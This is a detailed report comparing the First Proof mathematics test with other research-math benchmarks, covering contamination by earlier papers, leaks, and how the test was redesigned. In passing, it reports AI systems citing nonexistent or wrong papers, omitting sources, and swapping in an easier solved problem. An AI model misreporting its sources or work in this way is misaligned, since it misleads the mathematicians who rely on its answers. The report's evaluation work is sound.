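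At least one of the problems Paul Erdős left behind already had a published solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved problem 1089, apparently without the paper's author realising. The reference would be useful to a mathematician, but finding it required no new proof.

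Probably no math question is completely new. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," Litt told Howlett after the February round. A test that excluded every trace of earlier work would have no questions left, so what matters is how much of each solution was already available.

### Question 1: a sketch of the answer

Hairer's question came closest to a full leak. Howlett reports that Hairer had overlooked a partial proof deep in his own website when he picked the question. The Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, had archived the proof, so deleting the original would not have removed it from the web. People found the proof within days of the release.

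The note had evidently not come up in the weeks of selection trials. In the trial of 4 and 5 February, however, ChatGPT quoted it and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. Hairer rejected the answer because a rough outline in an unpublished note is not an acceptable basis for a proof by the standards of the mathematical literature.

Anyone who read the note learned that the answer was no and roughly why. They still had to prove the estimates, such as how fast the correction to the field grows at finer resolutions, but much of the method for that was available in an earlier paper. Hairer and his co-author Jacopo Peroni write that their proof relies strongly on that paper's ideas, and that the proof's two technical lemmas are very similar to lemmas there. A system that found both the note and the earlier paper would have had most of what it needed for the proof.

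Other attempts failed because they relied on a false assumption about the free field, which the literature could also have prevented. The mathematician Glimm observed long ago that the assumption holds in two dimensions but not in three. The systems may have applied the two-dimensional result to a three-dimensional problem.

So a leaked outline doesn't necessarily lead to a successful proof. But the note contradicts the organisers' claim that the answers "have never appeared on the internet". The March version of their paper still includes that claim and also describes the note in an appendix.

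### Question 9: the same theorem for groups of three

Kileel's question starts with a collection of *n* matrices, each with three rows and four columns. Taking one row from each of four matrices gives a 4 × 4 determinant, which is a single number. Each group of four matrices therefore has a block of 81 numbers, one for each possible choice of rows. Each block is then multiplied by its own factor. Kileel asks if there is a fixed list of polynomial equations that shows whether every factor is a product of four numbers, one for each matrix in the group.

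There is, and the equations come from putting all the blocks together into one large table with 3*n* rows. Each row of the original matrices has only four entries, so the large table has rank at most 4, and every row is a combination of the same four rows. Every 5 × 5 determinant taken from the table is therefore zero. The equations set these determinants, and those from three similar tables, to zero. The hard part is proving that factors of any other form violate at least one equation.

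Kileel, Miao and Lerman had published the corresponding theorem for groups of three in 2024. Kileel says a system that found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start". Howlett goes a little further, reporting that a nearly identical proof already existed.

The best AI answer used the same determinants as Kileel but proved the hard part differently. Kileel selected particular equations and used them to restrict the factors directly, while the AI system studied the symmetries of a geometric space called a Grassmannian. Kileel found the system's argument "somewhat fidgety". The system therefore probably didn't copy his proof, although the idea to use 5 × 5 determinants could have come from the 2024 paper. It had been instructed in the prompt not to search the web, but the paper could have been in its training data.

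Some other attempts claimed that no such equations exist, which a system that had properly learned the 2024 theorem probably would not have done, so if the paper did help, it did not help consistently.

### Question 5: an older proof as a template

Blumberg's question concerns a way of sorting objects with symmetries into levels. Hill and Yarnall had published a test for the standard version of this sorting. An object belongs to level *n* if, for each group of symmetries, the part of the object that those symmetries leave fixed has nothing below a certain dimension. That dimension is *n* divided by the number of symmetries in the group, rounded up.

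Question 5 asks for a similar test when the sorting may use only some of the subgroups. In the answer that Feng and colleagues published, Aletheia A openly generalises Hill and Yarnall's theorem. The new rule divides *n* by a different number, the size of the group divided by the size of its smallest permitted subgroup. For a group of six symmetries and level 12, the old rule gives 12/6 = 2. If the smallest permitted subgroup has three symmetries, the new divisor is 6/3 = 2, and the new rule gives 12/2 = 6. Aletheia A then proved a counting lemma that makes the argument work with the new divisor.

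The older paper clearly helped here. But it also helped the people who set the question, since Blumberg writes that his proof with Hill and Lawson closely follows the same outline. Hill co-authored both papers. It would be odd to mark an AI system down for building on the same paper the experts used, especially when it cited the source.

The literature helped other attempts much less. In the organisers' trial, several runs cited a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel for lemmas it does not contain, and one credited the result to a paper that does not exist.

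### Question 3: a solved problem next door

Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between arrangements, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. In the long run, such a process spends a fixed share of its time in each arrangement. Williams used certain polynomials to specify these shares and asked for rules for the jumps that do not use those polynomials.

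Williams, with Ayyer and Martin, had already found a suitable process for a simpler family of polynomials than the one in her question. In the trial, AI systems often substituted that simpler family and gave the published solution, which is correct for that family but doesn't answer her question.

The best attempts used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for building a Markov chain that spends a chosen share of its time in each state over the long run. Suppose a process should spend two thirds of its time in state A and one third in state B. It can do this by always jumping from B to A and jumping from A to B half the time. The two flows balance because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. The "half" in this rule is the ratio of the two desired shares, so applying the method to question 3 puts the forbidden polynomials into the rules. Some attempts replaced them with an equivalent formula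 that Williams had found with Ben Dali, which changes how the answer looks but doesn't fix the problem.

In the trial, the earlier work supplied an easier question to answer and a formula that hid a forbidden step. AI may still have been able to solve question 3. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that their AI models solved questions 3 and 10 after repeated prompting and checking, though the three were still auditing the proofs when they wrote the paper.

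### Question 10: a published shortcut without a citation

Kolda's iterative method for fitting a model to a table with missing entries must repeatedly calculate what the current guess predicts for each observed entry. Calculating each prediction separately takes about *nr* multiplications, where *n* is the number of rows in the table and *r* measures the complexity of the model. But much of the calculation is the same for every entry in a row. A program can do the shared part once, using *n*²*r* multiplications, and then needs only *r* more for each entry. With *n* = 100, *r* = 10 and 5,000 observed entries, this cuts the total from 5 million multiplications to 150,000.

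The best AI answer depended on a shortcut that Kolda had not thought of, although she found it obvious in hindsight. Google's and OpenAI's systems gave similar answers, so Kolda suspected that both had used a known result. She searched for the operation by name and found the main idea in a paper posted in January 2016, which neither system had cited.

The similarity suggests that the systems may have drawn on the 2016 paper, but the answers alone cannot show whether they remembered the shortcut, looked it up or worked it out independently. The paper did not solve Kolda's whole problem, so a system still had to recognise that the shortcut applied, choose a way to speed up the iterations and count the operations.

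Aletheia A also improved on the basic method by doing some of the computation in advance, so that the work in each iteration no longer depended on the number of observed entries. The experts preferred its answer to Aletheia B's, which did not include that step.

### Standard theorems

Some of the systems' borrowing was of known theorems that a specialist would also use, which would not count as leaked answers. In question 2, Aletheia A assumed that Nelson's integral is zero for every choice of a certain function and derived a contradiction, using theorems that Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika had published in the early 1980s. The only corrections that Feng and colleagues note are more precise references to two of those mathematicians' papers. In question 7, Aletheia B used a known theorem but credited it to the wrong people.

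Question 7 counts as contaminated under the broad definition because Weinberger's book had already posed it, but the book gave no solution for a system to copy.

### Where legitimate use of the literature ends

Mathematicians may use published results if they credit them. The organisers applied the same principle by allowing web searches and asking for precise citations. By that standard, Aletheia A used Hill and Yarnall's theorem properly in question 5. The systems in the trial did not meet the standard on question 10, although their mathematics was correct.

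Kolda considers the failure to cite sources a fatal weakness of current AI models. In her experience, they can assemble a solution from several papers, even when those papers use different terminology, but cannot reliably name the papers. She hopes to attribute the ideas better when she uses parts of the AI answer.

Tao quotes a recommendation from the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026. Under the recommendation, mathematicians who use automated tools have a duty to find and credit the sources behind a result, because the tools are known to be bad at this. In an autonomous test, nobody is there to add the credits that the tools leave out.

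However, good citations do not establish whether a test measures what it should. A system that copied a whole proof and cited it perfectly would be honest but would show only that it can search, while one that combined three uncited ideas in a new way might show real mathematical skill. A better measure for a test of proving is how much work remained once the solver had the source. No work remained for Erdős's problem 1089, but on question 9, a system that knew the 2024 theorem still had to prove the version for groups of four.

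Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. This difficulty remained after February because models in the second round were again good at finding obscure references, as Scientific American reported.

### A leak during the week

The encryption protected only the official solutions, and participants were sharing their own. Howlett reports that by the Monday after the release, Williams and her collaborators had received a great many claimed solutions by e-mail and social media. Hundreds of people had joined a Discord server to discuss the challenge, many with purported proofs from AI systems.

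At least one participating team's model seems to have found another team's work. During one run, Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their model had found a very recent write-up claiming to prove a theorem "suspiciously close to what it needed". They suspected that the write-up came from a competitor, and after that they told their models not to use any references from 2026.

The ban on 2026 material was a sensible but crude precaution. The questions had come out on 5 February, so the ban covered anything participants had posted since then, but it also excluded genuine papers from January. It depended on the model following the instruction and reading dates correctly, which is hard when a web page has no date. Armstrong and colleagues do not say which question the write-up concerned, so outsiders cannot check whether the write-up affected either of the proofs they announced.

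A leaked draft could also have done harm. Litt had looked at many of the proofs in circulation and found most of them bogus, so a system that relied on one could easily have built its argument on a false theorem. Armstrong and colleagues worried most about this. They propose a public registry that would record the checks people and AI systems had made of each paper. It would help researchers avoid false results, but it would not protect a test like First Proof, because a competitor's correct proof would pass every check and still reveal the answer.

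The evidence from DeepMind has the same gap, because the company's e-mail of 13 February rules out the official solutions as a source but not drafts by other participants. Feng and colleagues did not run Aletheia B on questions 2, 5 and 9 until that evening, when more than a week's worth of other people's attempts could have been online. No evidence shows that it used any of them, and its misreading of question 5 suggests that it did not copy an answer to that question. DeepMind's total did not depend on those late runs, because Aletheia A had answered all three questions correctly.

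### The scores without questions 1, 9 and 10

The table recounts the scores without the questions where earlier material was most useful, to show how much that material may have mattered. It first leaves out questions 1, 9 and 10, and then question 5 as well. Abouzaid and colleagues did not publish adjusted scores, so these were calculated for this report. They use OpenAI's own estimate of which proofs were correct and count Aletheia's disputed answer to question 8 as a success.

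| | All ten questions | Without 1, 9 and 10 | Without 1, 5, 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisers' trial** | 2 of 10 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| **Aletheia, best of two versions** | 6 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| **OpenAI** | 5 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

Without questions 1, 9 and 10, for which the authors reported earlier material, the publicly available models have no successes left in the organisers' trial. The companies' systems still do nearly as well, with Aletheia's success rate falling from 60% to 57% and OpenAI's from 50% to 43%. Between them, the two companies have likely proofs for six of the seven remaining questions, all except question 3. Earlier material of the kind reported therefore cannot explain most of the companies' results.

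No system in the table solved question 1, which had the worst leak. Removing a contaminated question normally lowers a score, but dropping this one would raise every system's percentage. Without that question alone, the scores would be 2, 6 and 5 out of nine.

These numbers are too small for firm conclusions. With seven questions, one proof changes the score by 14 percentage points, so one disputed verdict could erase Aletheia's lead over OpenAI. A system that could solve 20% of such questions would still fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). So the public models' score of zero does not show that they could solve only questions with close precedents. Even if the seven questions had been a random sample, Aletheia's four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 90%.

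Both correct answers in the trial were to questions on this short list, but the list depends partly on how well the systems did. Kolda found the 2016 paper because the AI systems had answered her question well and in similar ways. If they had failed, she would have had no particular reason to look, and question 10 might not be on the list. The mathematicians who wrote the other questions may have missed similar sources because they had no such reason to look. The overlap is therefore weak evidence, even though two questions chosen at random from the ten would both be among these three only about 7% of the time (3 of the 45 possible pairs).

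There is also a good case for counting questions 9 and 10 when judging whether AI can help with research lemmas. Mathematicians often extend a theorem from one case to the next, and the best AI answer to question 9 did this with its own proof. In question 10, the systems applied a known technique where an expert had not thought to use it, which is the kind of help she might want from a collaborator.

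Someone who wants to know how far AI can go beyond existing solutions has more reason to drop these questions, especially question 9. But then it is hard to justify keeping question 5, whose proof closely follows an older paper. A fairer adjustment would start with an equally thorough literature search for all ten questions, by people who did not know which ones the AI systems had solved.

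## How does the design compare with other tests of research mathematics?

First Proof's organisers published their questions and kept the answers secret for about a week. Other groups that test AI on research mathematics have hidden both questions and answers, used theorems newer than the models' training data, or set problems that nobody had solved.

### FrontierMath: private questions with short answers

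In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a bank of several hundred new problems written by expert mathematicians. The problems typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Twelve problems are public as samples, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and the rest are private.

The model can reason and run code up to a fixed limit, then submits a small Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A program grades the answer, giving one point if it is correct and nothing otherwise. Epoch can therefore grade every new model with little effort, but the format excludes questions whose whole difficulty lies in the proof. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues object in *IMProofBench* (2025) that it also lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut without fully solving the problem.

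The tests described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allowed web search because the questions are not online, so a model could find other people's papers but not the answers.

Epoch's questions still reach the companies whose models it tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by running the questions by hand through the ChatGPT website. That put them on OpenAI's computers, as First Proof's selection trials did with its own questions.

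### The dispute over OpenAI's access

OpenAI also had many of the solutions, because it had paid for the benchmark. Few people knew this until 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support at about the same time. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known who was funding the work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

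Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the statements and solutions of all but 50. OpenAI would get only the statements of those 50, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose solutions no AI developer had. Epoch was still finalising this set when it replied, and OpenAI had already announced o3's score.

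Epoch said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But it conceded that nothing in the contract had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians.

Access to the solutions matters because a problem that a program can grade is convenient for training. A developer can have a model try the problem many times and reward the attempts that match the answer. Abouzaid and colleagues mention this use in their comparison with First Proof. The Decoder reports that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement against training on the material, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to it.

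Later scores suggest that access made less difference than critics feared. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, so it had not memorized all 28, though it could have memorized a few. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic took the lead without access to the private problems, since OpenAI's access is exclusive.

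First Proof avoided this kind of dispute by taking no funding, and its authors promised not to consult for AI companies while working on it.

### How FrontierMath wore out

Keeping the problems private also meant that few people could check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If every fatal error had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect system would have scored about 67% on the old version.

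Publishing a test does not prevent errors either. Schmitt and colleagues cite an analysis that found about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* were probably wrong. But outsiders could do that analysis because they could read the questions.

Secrecy can stop a model from memorizing FrontierMath's answers, but the problems still became too easy. When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI reported that models solved under 2% of the problems. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 31% on the original Tier 4, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4 and called it saturated. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 98% would mean solving all but one.

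### IMProofBench: private questions with written proofs

IMProofBench, run from ETH Zurich by the team that later built ProofCouncil, also keeps its questions private, but like First Proof it asks for full proofs. The current version has 77 problems from 44 mathematicians, ranging from questions for a graduate oral exam to open research problems. Another specialist reviews each problem before the team accepts it. The models can search the web and use mathematical software.

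Many problems come with subquestions that a program can mark. One published sample requires a formula for the number of graphs in a certain family, which depends on a number *g*, and its subquestions require the count when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the first few counts correctly, then assumed without justification that the formula was quadratic, when it is cubic. The model still got credit for *g* = 3, so a program that checked only that answer would have missed the mistake.

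GPT-5.4 did best, completely solving 49% of the problems, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the subquestions, but that figure covers only 45 of the problems. Twenty-three of the 77 problems are open, and AI systems had solved only one of them. If the 49% covers all 77, GPT-5.4 must have solved about two thirds of the problems with known answers.

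The person who wrote a problem grades every answer to it from 0 to 3, without knowing which model produced the answer. To see how much the grade depends on the grader, Schmitt and colleagues had several people mark the same answers. They report about 90% agreement on the overall grade, counting grades one point apart as agreement. The graders gave exactly the same grade 56% of the time. Some of the additional graders marked a proof wrong because they did not know that a theorem it cited was real, which is a good argument for having the problem's author grade the answers.

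However, authors do not always have time to grade each new model. When a grade is missing, the team estimates it from the model's results on other problems and other models' results on the same problem, so some published scores rest partly on predictions.

Readers of IMProofBench's results have to trust the organisers and graders, because they can see neither the problems nor the proofs. With First Proof, anyone could read the AI answers that participants posted and the organisers' reasons for rejecting the answers from their own trial. IMProofBench also relies on AI companies' handling of data, since authors can try out a draft question on GPT-5.5 up to 20 times a day.

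A new paper can make a private problem easier even if the problem never leaks, so the team asks authors to revisit their problems and retire any that have become easier. It also keeps adding new ones. Web search can already help. GPT-5's score on the subquestions rose from about 52% to 60% when it could search but not run code, but the gain disappeared when it could do both.

### RealMath: theorems from new papers

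*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) uses public questions with public answers and relies on their being new. A program downloads mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv and looks for theorems with one exact answer. A language model then turns each theorem into a question. For example, one paper proves that there are *n*²/4 + 1 permutations of a certain kind when *n* is even, and the question is how many there are. The model being tested gets the question and the text of the paper up to the theorem, and its answer counts only if it matches exactly.

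The program kept only 407 of the 14,747 theorems it extracted from 4,000 papers dated 2022. It then discarded trivial questions, including some whose answers were obvious from the accompanying text, which left 280. The program also rejects inequalities and theorems that are interesting only for their proofs, so it would have rejected most of First Proof's questions.

In return, the method is cheap and can produce more than 70 new questions a month. Its users must trust the papers, the language model that writes the questions, and each developer's stated training cutoff, but they don't need anyone to keep a secret. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues read the questions and threw out about 6%. On the 633 questions from mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3 scored best, with 49%.

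A training cutoff doesn't limit what a model can look up. Every RealMath answer is in a public paper, immediately after the text that the model receives. A system with a browser could search for a sentence from that text, open the paper and read the theorem, even if the paper was posted yesterday. The test therefore works only with web access switched off. First Proof could allow web access because the official solutions were not yet readable anywhere.

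Zhang, Petrui and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing three models' scores on papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs. If the models had memorized answers, they should have done better on the older papers, but they did better on the newer ones. The team attributes this to developers training on a lot of mathematics from just before the cutoff, so that models know current topics best. Memorized answers do not seem to have helped these models much, though the newer theorems may have been easier.

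RealMath's published set includes papers from 2022, which most of the tested models could have trained on, although Abouzaid and colleagues describe the benchmark as using only questions posted after the tested model's training cutoff. The newest papers in the set date from March 2025, so current models may have trained on all of it. Protection against this lasts only if someone keeps running the program, and Schmitt and colleagues report that nobody is maintaining the benchmark.

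New papers may also be becoming less suitable for tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) reports that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A test made from such papers could include a theorem that the model being tested had helped to prove.

### FrontierMath Erdős: problems without a known answer

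Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, uses problems that were unsolved when the test began, so there were no answers to leak. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and each had to be important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

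The oldest is problem 1, from 1931, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, have this property. So does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that the answer is no, because the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

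A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A checking program confirms that the submission proves exactly the original statement and adds no new assumptions, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. People only have to trust Lean, the checker and the translation of each conjecture into Lean. But writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task, so a model could find a correct argument and still score nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

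Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra's disproof of problem 1 came from the same run but didn't count, because it cost $405. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

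According to Epoch AI's results page, people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

Contamination is still possible in two ways. The first is that published solutions will enter the training data of later models. No model Epoch had tested by late October had a published cutoff after June 2026, so none could have learned a solution in training. For later models, Epoch plans to leave out the problems solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but it removes the problems that proved solvable and keeps those nobody has solved. Astra's benchmark run would score zero on the 51 conjectures still open in October.

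The second, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, is that a model can solve an open problem mostly by recombining published ideas. The models had no internet access, but they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A problem can also be listed as open when an overlooked paper has already solved it, as happened with problem 1089. Such an oversight is less likely for these 68 problems because most have had decades of attention.

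Failures on Bloom's conjectures are harder to interpret than failures on First Proof. A system that fails on a First Proof question has missed a proof of about five pages, but one that fails on a conjecture may have missed something easy or may have faced a problem that nobody can solve for another century. Adamczewski and Bloom see it as an advantage of First Proof that every question has a known solution, but they doubt that the questions are hard enough for current systems.

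### What each design gives up

| | FrontierMath | IMProofBench | RealMath | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Most questions and answers, though OpenAI has some of both | Questions and answers | None | None needed at the start | Answers only, for about a week |
| **Public scrutiny** | 12 sample problems | A sample problem | Full | Full | Questions at once, solutions a week later |
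| **Reuse** | Yes, until models solve nearly everything | Yes, until the author retires the problem | Only for models with an earlier cutoff | Yes, until someone publishes a solution | None |
| **Number of items** | 338 | 77, plus 129 subquestions | 633 from mathematics papers | 68 | 10 |
| **Cost of grading** | Very low | High, since authors read each proof | Very low | Very low | High, since experts read each proof |
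| **Is there a known solution?** | Yes, though many needed correcting | For 54 of the 77 | Yes, if the paper is right | No | Yes |

First Proof's main trade-offs are that it has few problems and can't reuse them. Grading also takes a lot of reviewers' time. For the October round, First Proof brought thirty reviewers together for two days to mark the work of five systems. Epoch can test another model on FrontierMath Erdős without needing mathematicians to grade its answers.

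FrontierMath and IMProofBench are more useful for choosing between AI systems, because they have more questions and allow repeatable comparisons. First Proof is better for judging whether the questions are realistic and the proofs are good, because outsiders can read both. FrontierMath Erdős is the best of the five for testing whether AI can settle questions that mathematicians have failed to answer, but it shows little about how well AI can prove ordinary lemmas.

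### Was First Proof the first of its kind?

Abouzaid and colleagues' claim to be first rests on combining four features: current research questions that require proofs, public release of those questions, answers that had never been public, and free use of the web. They compare First Proof with FrontierMath, IMProofBench and RealMath, and the claim holds against those three. IMProofBench, the closest of them, was already using unpublished proof questions with web search in 2025, so First Proof mainly added public questions. RealMath's questions and answers are both public, and it does not require proofs. FrontierMath's questions are mostly private and have short answers.

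Tests built on unsolved problems are harder to distinguish from First Proof, because their problems also have no public answers and none of the four features requires anybody to know the answer. Schmitt and colleagues mention the UQ dataset of 2025, which collects unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange forums, many of them mathematical. UQ published questions without public answers before First Proof did, but its questions did not have to come from working mathematicians' research, and no experts systematically checked the proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Its solutions are objects that a program can test, such as graphs or polynomials, rather than proofs.

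People had also been trying AI systems on Erdős's problems since early 2025, and by the end of that year this had become common. The problems were public and came from real research, and mathematicians often judged the proofs. These attempts arguably combined all four features before First Proof did, but they were not an organised test with a fixed set of questions.

First Proof does not fully meet two of its own conditions. Its organisers picked the questions by hand, so the set is not a sample of what mathematicians are working on, and a sketch of Hairer's answer was already online. First Proof still seems to have been the first organised test to publish research questions whose proofs the organisers already had but had not yet released.

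## What did the organisers change in the second and third rounds?

The organisers dropped that arrangement from their official tests after one round. In June and October 2026 they kept both the questions and the answers private, ran the AI systems themselves, had experts grade the proofs, and then published everything together. They still used problems that mathematicians had come across naturally in their research and had solved but not made public. They seem to have been satisfied with the kind of question, but not with how people had tried the questions and judged the answers.

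| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the problems** | Ten of the eleven organisers | Outside mathematicians | Mathematicians in many fields |
| **Longest human proof** | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| **Problems became public** | Before testing | After grading | After grading |
| **Who ran the AI systems** | Participants | The organisers | The organisers |
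| **Time allowed** | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who judged the proofs** | Volunteers on a message board | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| **Form of the verdict** | None | One of four grades | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |

### Choosing problems in private

Abouzaid, Srivastava, Ward and Williams ran the second round, and 17 outside mathematicians contributed the ten problems. This eased the shortage of questions, but it also meant that more people knew the problems before their release. The organisers asked contributors not to discuss a candidate problem with any AI system before its release, except under zero data retention. Under that arrangement, an AI provider keeps neither the query nor the answer after processing, so it cannot later train a model on them or let staff read them. The organisers still had to trust a company to delete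 their queries, but they no longer had to trust it to store them for days or weeks without using them, as they had in the February trials.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models. The team then dropped the two candidates for which the trials had revealed a shortcut in the literature. The February trials had also checked for existing answers, but Kileel's question passed even though something closely related to it was already in print. The new rule was stricter because it was also meant to exclude problems that a closely related proof would settle.

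Gilbert, one of the contributors, describes the trials in *First Proof, Second Proof*. The group prepared about 20 problems. Under zero data retention, the models did not search the web, and they made up some of their references. Some people at the workshop thought the proofs were more often right without web access. Trials of this kind can show what a model remembers, but they are a weaker test of what it could find online. The systems in the official test had internet access. The trials also left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later solved five of the ten problems.

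Before the test, each contributor also wrote a statement about how new the argument was, how the proof worked and how hard the problem seemed. In February, Kolda had looked for earlier work on her question only after AI systems answered it well. Writing the statement in advance avoids this hindsight, because the contributor has to name the closest known work before anyone knows which problems the systems will solve. An expert refereed each human proof, and some contributors revised theirs as a result.

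### Why the answers no longer needed a lock

In February anyone could read the questions during the test, so the organisers had to hide the answers and publish a sealed record of them. In the June round, participants did not see the questions until the test was over. Each academic team handed over its software, OpenAI supplied a prompt for its model, and the organisers ran all four systems between 28 May and 1 June. They published the problems, the human proofs, the AI proofs and the referees' reports on 10 June. This meant that no participant could post a draft for a competitor's system to find during the test, and nobody had to prove afterwards that they had finished before a deadline.

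The organisers rented a fresh computer for each system, loaded the software and a file with the ten problems, and collected the system's output when it finished or after 24 hours. Each system got each problem once. It could call AI models and download papers, but the network blocked incoming connections from everyone except the person running the test, so developers could not log in to suggest a strategy. OpenAI's staff had suggested strategies in February, and the company wrote in *First Proof submissions* that it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous experiment with the organisers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the people running the systems knew them only as A, B, C and D.

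Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of the AI systems "near-guaranteed". They don't explain why it isn't fully guaranteed, but software with an outgoing connection could in principle send the problems to its developers and wait for help. A team that tried this would probably have been caught, since the organisers published the code and the logs.

A private test requires readers to trust the organisers more. Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention publishing a hash or a sealed file before the June test, so outsiders cannot confirm that the contributors finished their proofs and statements before anyone saw the AI answers. Posting a hash on 27 May would have settled this with very little effort.

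The organisers kept the public format for a separate "community experiment" with a smaller set of problems. They planned to release two problems on 17 June, publish the solutions a week later, and add several more problems over the following weeks. Anyone could take part with any AI system. The organisers would not verify the results, but they asked for a complete transcript and a record of the tokens or money used. Gilbert's problem went into this set. In the April trials the models had struggled with one step of her proof, but OpenAI then announced so many results in combinatorics that she expected models to manage the step soon. The trial results may therefore already have been out of date by the end of May.

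### Blind refereeing

The organisers gave each AI proof a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Marmot, and only the editors knew which system had written it, so that referees wouldn't be kinder to a famous company's system or harsher on it. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them read each proof. This guaranteed that somebody read every proof, which the message board in February had not.

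Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In February, DeepMind's experts had disagreed about how much revision is minor, so the June referees got a test for borderline cases. If a proof contained an error, the revision was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, no matter how poor its writing or citations were.

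Referees also received a modest research payment. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Williams called grading an AI solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

### The June results

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, the harness from Zurich and Aarhus, passed six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each passed five, and Momus, a harness from Princeton, passed one. The table sets the results next to what the contributors had written about difficulty:

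| No. | Field | Contributors' account of the difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days to find the example | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for someone who knows an earlier proof, perhaps years otherwise | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge; needs a link to a distant conjecture | ProofCouncil |
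| 4 | Metric geometry | About two weeks, part-time | None |
| 5 | Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | ProofCouncil |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | All four |
| 8 | Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | None |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long for someone who knows a certain trick | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
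| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |

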